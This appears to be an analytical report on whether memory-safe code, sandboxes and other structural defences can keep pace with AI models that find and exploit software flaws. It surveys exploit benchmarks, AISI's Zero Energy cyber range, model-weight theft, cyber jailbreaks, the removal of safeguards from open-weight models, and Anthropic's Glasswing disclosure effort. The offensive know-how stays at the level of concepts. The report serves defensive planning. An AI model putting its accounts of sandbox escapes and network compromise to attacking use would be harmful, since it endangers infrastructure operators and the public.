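# Can Structural Hardening Outpace AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovery in Critical Infrastructure?

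## How software flaws become break-ins, and what structural hardening changes

Structural hardening means designing software and machines so that a whole class of security flaws cannot occur, or so that a flaw that does occur lets an intruder do very little. The usual alternative is to find and fix flaws one at a time. Most hardening techniques are decades old: programming languages that check every use of memory, mathematical proofs about code, and enclosures that confine a program after an attacker has taken it over. Their cost kept them out of much existing software. Leaving them out seemed tolerable for a long time because turning a flaw into a break-in took scarce experts weeks of work.

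AI has cut that time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes break-in programs that an Anthropic model wrote in hours and that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. If attackers can buy such work cheaply, defences that relied on it being expensive need reassessing, especially in critical infrastructure and in the data centres that hold the most capable AI models.

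### From mistake to break-in

A login program might set aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for the password a user types, and use the next 8 bytes to record whether the user has logged in. Zero means no, and any other value means yes. If a stranger types 24 characters and the program copies them all without checking the length, the first 16 fill the buffer and the last 8 overwrite the record. The password is wrong, but the record is no longer zero, so the program treats the stranger as logged in. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Dan Wallach, a program manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, uses nearly the same program as a teaching example, with a few lines of the language C in which a long input overwrites a neighbouring "success" flag.

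The missing length check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone break a security rule. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be difficult. Real programs rarely keep anything so useful to an attacker beside the buffer, and most overlong inputs just crash them. An attacker has to work out which bytes will have a useful effect, and often has to combine several flaws to get one.

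A patch is a corrected version of the program, here one with the length check added, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no patch exists when someone finds or uses it. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, so machines without the patch may be at greater risk the week after its release than the week before.

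### Memory, logic and configuration

The overflow in the login program is a memory error, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not be using at that moment. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) separates errors of space from errors of time. In an error of space, the program goes past the end of its own memory, as above. In an error of time, such as a "use after free", it gives memory back and later uses it anyway, when something else may occupy it. Reading out of bounds can be as bad as writing. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read sensitive memory because the code used a length supplied by the other side without checking it. C and its descendant C++ leave all these checks to the programmer. Most other languages do them automatically, which makes programs somewhat slower and gives programmers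 less control.

In a logic error, the code runs as its author wrote it but enforces the wrong rule, such as accepting a forged certificate or letting an anonymous visitor become an administrator. Because no forbidden memory access takes place, the automated tools that catch overflows miss these errors, and memory-safe languages don't prevent them. Injection flaws, where a program passes a user's text to another component that executes it as a command, fit best in this category, although some researchers treat them as a separate one.

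The last family needs no defect in the code. Somebody leaves a default password in place, gives an account more rights than it needs, or has a password stolen. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes this family in its definition of *vulnerability*, which covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in systems. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Where the way in was known, attackers first got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of cases, by phishing in 16% and by abusing credentials in 13%. The data end in November 2025, before the AI models of 2026, so the share for exploitation has probably not fallen since. Verizon also found that half of the weak passwords and misconfigured permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months to fix.

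Memory errors made up about 70% of the flaws in two counts, one by Microsoft and one by the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Each covered only its own software, though people often repeat the figure as if it held for software in general. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) gives it for flaws in the company's products that received a CVE, a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and traces the memory errors to C and C++ code. Chromium's *Memory safety*, a page from around 2020, gives it for 912 high-severity or critical bugs found since 2015 in released versions of Chrome. Half of the memory errors in Chrome were uses after free.

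So the figure describes known flaws in some very large C and C++ codebases at the end of the 2010s. It no longer holds even at Google, whose share fell from roughly 75% in 2019 to below 20% by 2025, according to a Microsoft executive in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026).

It also counts the flaws that people found, which may not be the ones attackers used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) tracked 90 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was public, and roughly 35% were memory errors. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) allows a rough cross-check because it lists how many flaws of each type appear in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Those counts add up to 123, of which plain memory errors make up 39, a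 little under a third. The largest single entry is operating-system command injection, with 20. Memory errors are more prominent in Verizon's ranking, reported in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. They are four of the five most common weaknesses among catalogued exploited flaws, if confusion between data types is included.

This disagreement is partly about how to draw the categories and partly about what the attackers were targeting. Charrier and colleagues found that command injection was common in the web-facing appliances at the edge of company networks, while use-after-free errors remained a leading way into browsers and operating-system kernels. The share of memory errors is probably well above 35% for a target that relies on kernels to isolate its internal systems, but it may hardly matter for one with a badly written login page on the internet.

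### Patches, friction and barriers

There are three quite different things a defender can do about the overflow in the login program.

One is to find it and patch it, which removes that flaw and leaves the next one where it was.

Another approach is to add what engineers call mitigations, which leave unknown flaws in place but make them harder to exploit. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can put a secret value after the buffer and have the program halt if that value changes. The operating system can shuffle the layout of memory each time the program starts, so that an attacker who can overwrite part of memory does not know what is stored there.

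The third option is a barrier. In a memory-safe language, the seventeenth byte never overwrites the record, because the compiler rejects the code or the running program stops. A barrier can also contain a flaw without removing it. A sandbox, for example, limits what the login program can reach, even when an attacker controls it. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, can also guard against logic errors, provided that the specification includes the right rule.

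The industry has relied heavily on patches and mitigations. Under the heading "We've tried everything!", Wallach lists a dozen measures, including developer training, sandboxing and the shuffling of memory. Microsoft reported in 2019 that the share of its catalogued flaws that were memory errors had barely changed in over a decade, despite code review, training and automated analysis. That is good evidence that such efforts do not stop programmers from making memory errors, but weaker evidence against mitigations. Mitigations are meant to make the errors harder to exploit, and a count of flaws does not measure that.

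Cheap machine labour changes the value of mitigations most. Carlini and colleagues warn that defences may become much weaker where their "security value comes primarily from friction rather than hard barriers". Friction is anything that makes an attack tedious without making it impossible. The cost of an exploit is the hours it would take on an undefended system, multiplied by the factor by which mitigations increase that work and by the hourly cost of labour. With invented but not absurd values of 10 hours, a factor of 20 and $150 an hour for an expert, mitigations raise the cost from $1,500 to $30,000, and many attackers give up. If a machine does the same work for $1 an hour, mitigations still multiply the cost by 20, but only from $10 to $200.

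Cheap labour does not weaken patching in quite the same way, since defenders can also buy it to look for flaws and write fixes. If no sequence of steps leads through a barrier, the price of each step is irrelevant. David Weston, the executive whom SiliconANGLE interviewed, described the older attitude with some regret: "We said we're safe because this is rare and it costs a lot."

The line between friction and barrier is harder to draw than this suggests. Carlini and colleagues call the shuffling of the kernel's memory layout a hard barrier, but the same article describes the model repeatedly getting past it by using one flaw to learn where things were and another to overwrite them. A defence that one more ordinary flaw can defeat looks like friction, so this report treats it as friction. Friction still had some value in April 2026. The model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider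 could trigger over a network, but it failed to exploit any of them in several thousand attempts, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. What an attacker would still need is more useful to know than the label, whether that is more hours, one more ordinary flaw, or a mistake inside the barrier itself.

Every barrier depends on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold, and that base can have flaws. Barriers may also replace one harm with another. When a memory-safe program stops instead of overwriting adjacent memory, the intruder stays out but the service goes down. Wallach mentions a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare that began with such a stop in a program written in Rust, the best-known memory-safe language for low-level code. Stopping is much better than exposing a secret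 file, but whether it is better for a water pump depends on what happens when the controller halts.

### What needs protecting

In the United States, critical infrastructure is a legal category. It covers assets, systems and networks so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety, a definition that Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* repeats. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recognises 16 sectors, including energy, water, transport, finance and communications. Many of them run on operational technology, the computers that control pumps, turbines and power switches.

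AI's place in this scheme is unsettled. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centres a seventeenth sector. A CISA official in GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* did not want to count AI itself as critical infrastructure but thought the data centres and communications behind it "are probably critical". A programme the government introduced in July 2026 lets CISA's director add single companies to existing sectors, and a former CISA official told CyberScoop he expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data-centre operators to be added.

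The advocacy group ARI uses "AI compute infrastructure" to mean the specialised facilities that run AI workloads and the hardware in them. An AI training cluster is the part of this infrastructure that produces new models. It has thousands of processors, often tens of thousands, on a network fast enough for them to work together on one calculation for weeks. It also has storage, job-scheduling software, accounts for researchers and administrators, and controllers for power and cooling. Much of this is ordinary software, with flaws from all three families.

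The cluster produces a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. After most break-ins, the owner can replace the stolen password, patch the server or restart the pump, but neither these repairs nor deleting the original weights affects a copy on someone else's machine. The copy runs without any contact with the model's developer, so the developer can't disable it by closing an account or withholding updates, and its new holder can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Newer models make a stolen one less valuable commercially, but it can still do as much harm as when it was stolen.

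Because one successful theft is enough, small risks add up over time. If the chance of a successful theft is 2% in any month, the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%.

### Two rates

Whether hardening can win therefore depends on speed. The first rate is how fast attackers gain usable exploits against the systems that matter. An exploit stops being usable when the owner closes the flaw, so the average number of usable exploits equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the time each stays usable. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to completely fix a flaw known to be exploited. If attackers gained two exploits a month against some system and each lasted 43 days, they would hold nearly three at any given time. Faster patching shortens the 43 days, but only barriers or a shortage of flaws left to find can reduce the number of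 new exploits each month.

The second rate is how fast owners install barriers in places where an attacker would otherwise get through. Rewriting a photo app does not protect the software that separates one customer from another in a data centre. Risk also does not fall in proportion to coverage. Closing nine of ten routes to a model's weights makes an attack harder, but an attacker with a working exploit for the tenth can still steal the whole model.

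## How AI systems find and exploit vulnerabilities, and how fast they improve

How quickly attackers gain usable exploits depends on how quickly they can find flaws and turn them into exploits. Automated tools were finding some flaws long before language models could. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs and records the ones that crash it. The tool doesn't analyze the program, so each test takes little compute. Fuzzing often finds flaws that a random input has a fair chance of triggering, but it tends to miss those that require several unlikely conditions at once.

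### Searching by reading

A language model running as an agent can issue commands and act on the results, and it searches more like a human reviewer. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a machine without internet access and gave Claude Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, perhaps that the code doesn't check a certain length. It tests the hypothesis by running the program, adding debugging code if useful, and revises or drops the hypothesis if the program behaves properly. It then either reports that it found nothing or describes the flaw and provides an input that makes the program fail.

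A single run examines little of the code, so the researchers started many. They first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, starting with the highest-rated. Another copy read their bug reports and discarded those that were correct but trivial.

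Confirming a report of a memory error takes hardly any judgement. A tool named AddressSanitizer halts the program when it makes a forbidden memory access, which a flaw the model only imagined can't cause. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and every one was real. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect logic errors, so a reviewer has to know what the program should have done. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. Their results are therefore better evidence about C and C++ code than about the flaws that would remain in a memory-safe language.

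A flaw in FFmpeg, a video library used by many large services, shows how reading code can reveal bugs that random testing is likely to miss. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which part of the picture. The slice counter can go higher than the table can record, and the table's largest number also serves as its marker for "no owner". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, but in a frame with tens of thousands, a slice's number can match the marker, and the program then writes outside its memory. A random input is very unlikely to create that situation, but someone who reads both pieces of code can see the mismatch. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, and fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it ever since. The flaw was not very dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be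 hard to turn into a working exploit.

The oldest flaw they described was 27 years old and lay in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash the machine remotely, which required two small mistakes and an arithmetic overflow to occur together. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, at a few hundred dollars each. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

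By April 2026 the team had thousands more findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. Professional contractors checked 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Most of the findings had not yet been patched. One was in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language.

### From flaw to exploit

Earlier models could find flaws but were much worse at exploiting them. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway to control in another 29 cases. These exploits ran against the engine without the rest of the browser. In a separate case, though, Mythos Preview chained four flaws to escape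 both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

On roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity levels once, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a developer can't easily make a model much better at programming without also making it better at writing exploits. Getting an exploit from Mythos Preview also takes little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for exploits overnight and had a complete one in the morning.

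Two benchmarks from May 2026 measure the skill more systematically. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real flaws that developers have since patched: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to make the program run unauthorized code. It proves its success by fetching a secret that only such code can reach. A second model checks whether the agent used the intended flaw.

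With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview captured the secret another 69 times by a route other than the assigned flaw. Usually an agent came across a more powerful flaw nearby, but sometimes it concluded that the assigned flaw was unworkable and searched for another. Patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped those attacks. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, or about $260 per successful exploit when failures are included.

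Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on:

| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 browser engine | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

This is about the closest anyone has come to measuring friction. The defences, mostly mitigations such as shuffled memory layouts, stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. Some of those exploits might have succeeded with more time. In a longer experiment with a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after half an hour, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

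The V8 row complicates a simple distinction between mitigations and barriers. V8's defences include a sandbox that confines damage to a region of the engine's memory, yet Mythos Preview kept a larger share of its exploits against V8 than against either of the other targets. This may be partly because the collection includes flaws in the sandbox itself, which an attacker can look for.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested only V8, with all its deployed defences on. It used 41 known flaws and gave the agent the patch for each, simulating an attacker who studies a fix that some users have not yet installed. It automatically checked for 16 abilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code, through limited control inside the sandbox and access to memory outside it, to running any code the attacker likes. Publicly available models routinely reached and triggered the flaws, but of these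 only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, and on only one flaw. Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of the 41.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second set of runs, in which the test software prompted models that stopped too early, brought the model's total to 21. In one case the model carried out a plan that Lee had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Full control here means control of the engine's process, roughly one browser tab, so an attacker would still need a way out of the tab.

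Models improved quickly on this test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Goryachev, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*). But it scored only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Public write-ups of the older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the newer flaws may be harder. Either way, 39.0% is probably the better guide to how the model would do against a new V8 patch. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in May, though the two runs may not have used comparable settings.

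### Whether discovery improved as much

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

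No benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities still left the best models room to improve, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, just after Anthropic began giving defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing. The programme also came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase may reflect greater spending as well as greater ability. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unreported one.

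The clearest counter-example is curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier tools were already very good. The result could also mean that curl has few findable flaws left, which would be encouraging for defenders able to audit their code as heavily.

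Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This is useful because experts have limited time to check reports, but it is different from finding flaws that nothing else could have found.

Tests on current products avoid part of the difficulty because nobody tells the model what is wrong with them. The security company Irregular runs one, FrontierCyber, on real software and hardware. Each challenge sets a security objective, such as running code on a server, without a planted flaw or a prepared route. Depending on the challenge, a model may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

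Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted to be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%. The predictions were evidently rough, since Sol did slightly better as the predicted difficulty rose. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, and Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

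Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One was a memory error in a widely used database system that let the model run commands on the server. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, with the sandbox off. The model also found that, on an up-to-date mobile device, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. That looks like a logic error, which a memory-safe language would not have prevented.

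Similar work has extended to equipment closer to pumps and power switches. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) treats new findings in embedded software as a sign that critical infrastructure is still weak.

### Zero Energy

Breaking into an organisation usually takes many steps on many machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can do this alone on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a weakly defended company with about 20 machines and a planted attack route of 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding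 past earlier projections* reports later results of 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Zero Energy is a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack path. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Active Directory forests in the network, one each for corporate work, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across a network. A forest is its outermost unit and has its own administrators, so an attacker who controls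 one forest should not automatically control another. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for privileged tasks, and machines ran protective software and signed or encrypted their internal traffic.

The models began on a machine with a network connection but no account. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this objective.

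GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three models tested, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although AISI thinks it might have with more time or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about services they could not at first access, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

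AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. But neither filters nor refusals would stop someone who had stolen the model's weights.

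The network also had no defenders. A security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra at work. The test can't show whether the team would have noticed, but the models seem to be improving more slowly at hiding than at breaking in. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%.

An error in the range's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, which let them reach protected services without first taking over an outward-facing machine. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold, and says the next version of the range will test inside and outside starting points separately.

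AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November on machines last patched before September, so the systems were at least ten weeks behind. That is worse than the 43-day median Verizon found for fixing flaws that attackers were already exploiting, but many real organisations are slower than the median. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

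The most important omission for structural hardening is virtualization-based security, which AISI had to switch off because it worked poorly on a range that itself ran inside virtual machines. The feature runs Windows on top of a hypervisor, the software layer that keeps virtual machines apart, and the hypervisor reserves some memory that even the Windows kernel cannot read. Credential Guard, part of the feature, keeps login secrets there, so an intruder who takes over Windows on one machine can't simply copy them and use them on another.

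Credential Guard is among the closest things to a structural barrier in an ordinary Windows network, and the models never faced it. Zero Energy is strong evidence that current models can defeat careful configuration, access rules and commercial protective software when nobody is watching, but it is almost no evidence about whether isolation by a hypervisor would have stopped them. Credential Guard might have blocked some of the intermediate steps, but it does not protect the final target, the central account database on the servers that run a domain.

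Running the same test with the feature on would give good evidence of whether it blocks attacks or only makes them more expensive. If the models still got in but the median cost rose from $168 to, say, $400, the feature would appear only to add expense. Repeated failure, however much AISI spent, would suggest that it blocks attacks.

AISI and Irregular tested different things, so their results on whether these models can beat hardened targets don't contradict each other. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can either develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. AISI's result supports the rating under the second condition. Irregular's Elite challenges bear more on individual products with strong defences,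 where Astra failed. That failure is only modestly reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero on Zero Energy, and less than three months after Sol, OpenAI released a model that solved it in every finished run.

### How fast the models improve

AISI tracks progress using a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human expert and still be completed by the model with a stated reliability. A model with a two-hour horizon at 80% reliability would complete about four out of five tasks that take an expert two hours.

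In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. That estimate was measured at 80% reliability, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Over two years, the horizon would grow to 8 times its length at the first rate and about 34 times at the second. METR, a nonprofit research group, found a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering, which fits Anthropic's view that exploit writing improves along with general coding ability.

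Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend had predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a steeper trend. Both models succeeded nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks, and without the token limit, their success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a reliable horizon. AISI has since built harder tests, but Zero Energy gives success rates on one network, which are not enough to calculate a new doubling time. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence of a slowdown.

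How fast attackers gain exploits depends on how many flaws are left to find, how much attackers spend, and which models they can use, so a doubling time doesn't measure that either. The most capable models are available only through their developers, who can monitor customers and cut them off. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

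AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the longer cyber ranges. AISI gives the cyber range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which is at the upper end of AISI's estimate.

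The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra will be free to download between January and April 2027.

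## Whether finding and patching flaws can keep up

If free models match GPT-6 Astra in early 2027, defenders who can already use closed models have a head start of a few months. Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to use such a head start. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

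Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that the project's partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month. The open-source results are more informative, because Anthropic counted how many flaws reached each stage on the way to a patch.

### From candidate to installed patch

The model reports a suspected flaw, called a candidate. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and rates its severity again. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it yet, the reviewers write a report for the project's maintainers, who write a patch and release it. The owners of affected machines then have to install it.

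The November figures below come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May totals for reports and patches of all severities.

| Stage | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by reviewers | 1,752 | n/a | 6,376 |
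| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | n/a | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Most candidates stall at review, mainly because there aren't enough people to check them. False alarms are a lesser cause. Of the 1,752 serious candidates that reviewers had assessed by May, 90.6% were real flaws, and 62.4% were both real and as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic still called itself "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Between the two dates in the table, its models added about 91 candidates a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day for the flaws it had reported.

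Confirmed flaws also wait to be reported. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it lacks the capacity to report. Another 3,225 reports went out without outside review, often because maintainers had asked for everything at once. In October Anthropic turned this practice into a service, OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with serious reports, and concedes that many cannot.

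Skipping review moves the work to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, the heavily audited library in which Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw, received 45 unreviewed reports. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, they had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Most projects have more undiscovered flaws than curl, so a larger share of their reports would probably be confirmed, but their maintainers would still have to read every one.

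Writing a patch for a serious flaw takes two weeks on average, according to Anthropic. That average can only include finished patches, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Unpaid volunteers do most of the triage and patching for JavaScript software (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). No emergency came up during the break, but the foundation still published a record 34 vulnerabilities that September.

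Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count in May. Many projects were still within the 90 days that its policy normally allows before it publishes a flaw. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. And maintainers were overloaded, so even fairly slow reporting added to a queue they could not clear.

The 90-day deadlines no longer explain why so many flaws remain unpatched, and overload among maintainers now best fits the numbers. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and their deadlines passed in August. Even if all 629 patches counted by November were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed less than 40% of them in more than five months. Unannounced fixes might raise the figure somewhat, although Anthropic uses Claude to look for them.

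Companies that fix their own code have been much faster. Anthropic's customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single Firefox release. Patching is apparently not that hard when whoever finds the flaw also owns the code and has paid staff to change it.

### Disputes over the numbers

VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, reported only 217 fixes by November, and only 15 of them since early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the total, which is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard's separate count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months, so work had not stopped. The dashboard is probably the better guide, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. VulnCheck researcher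 Patrick Garrity had also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as were marked fixed in the ledger.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) said in June that there was "something fishy about the data". He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details, and denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Overloaded maintainers are enough to explain the missing patches, but his complaint about trust is stronger. The ledger lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered its account, but they can't judge the flaw until Anthropic publishes the details.

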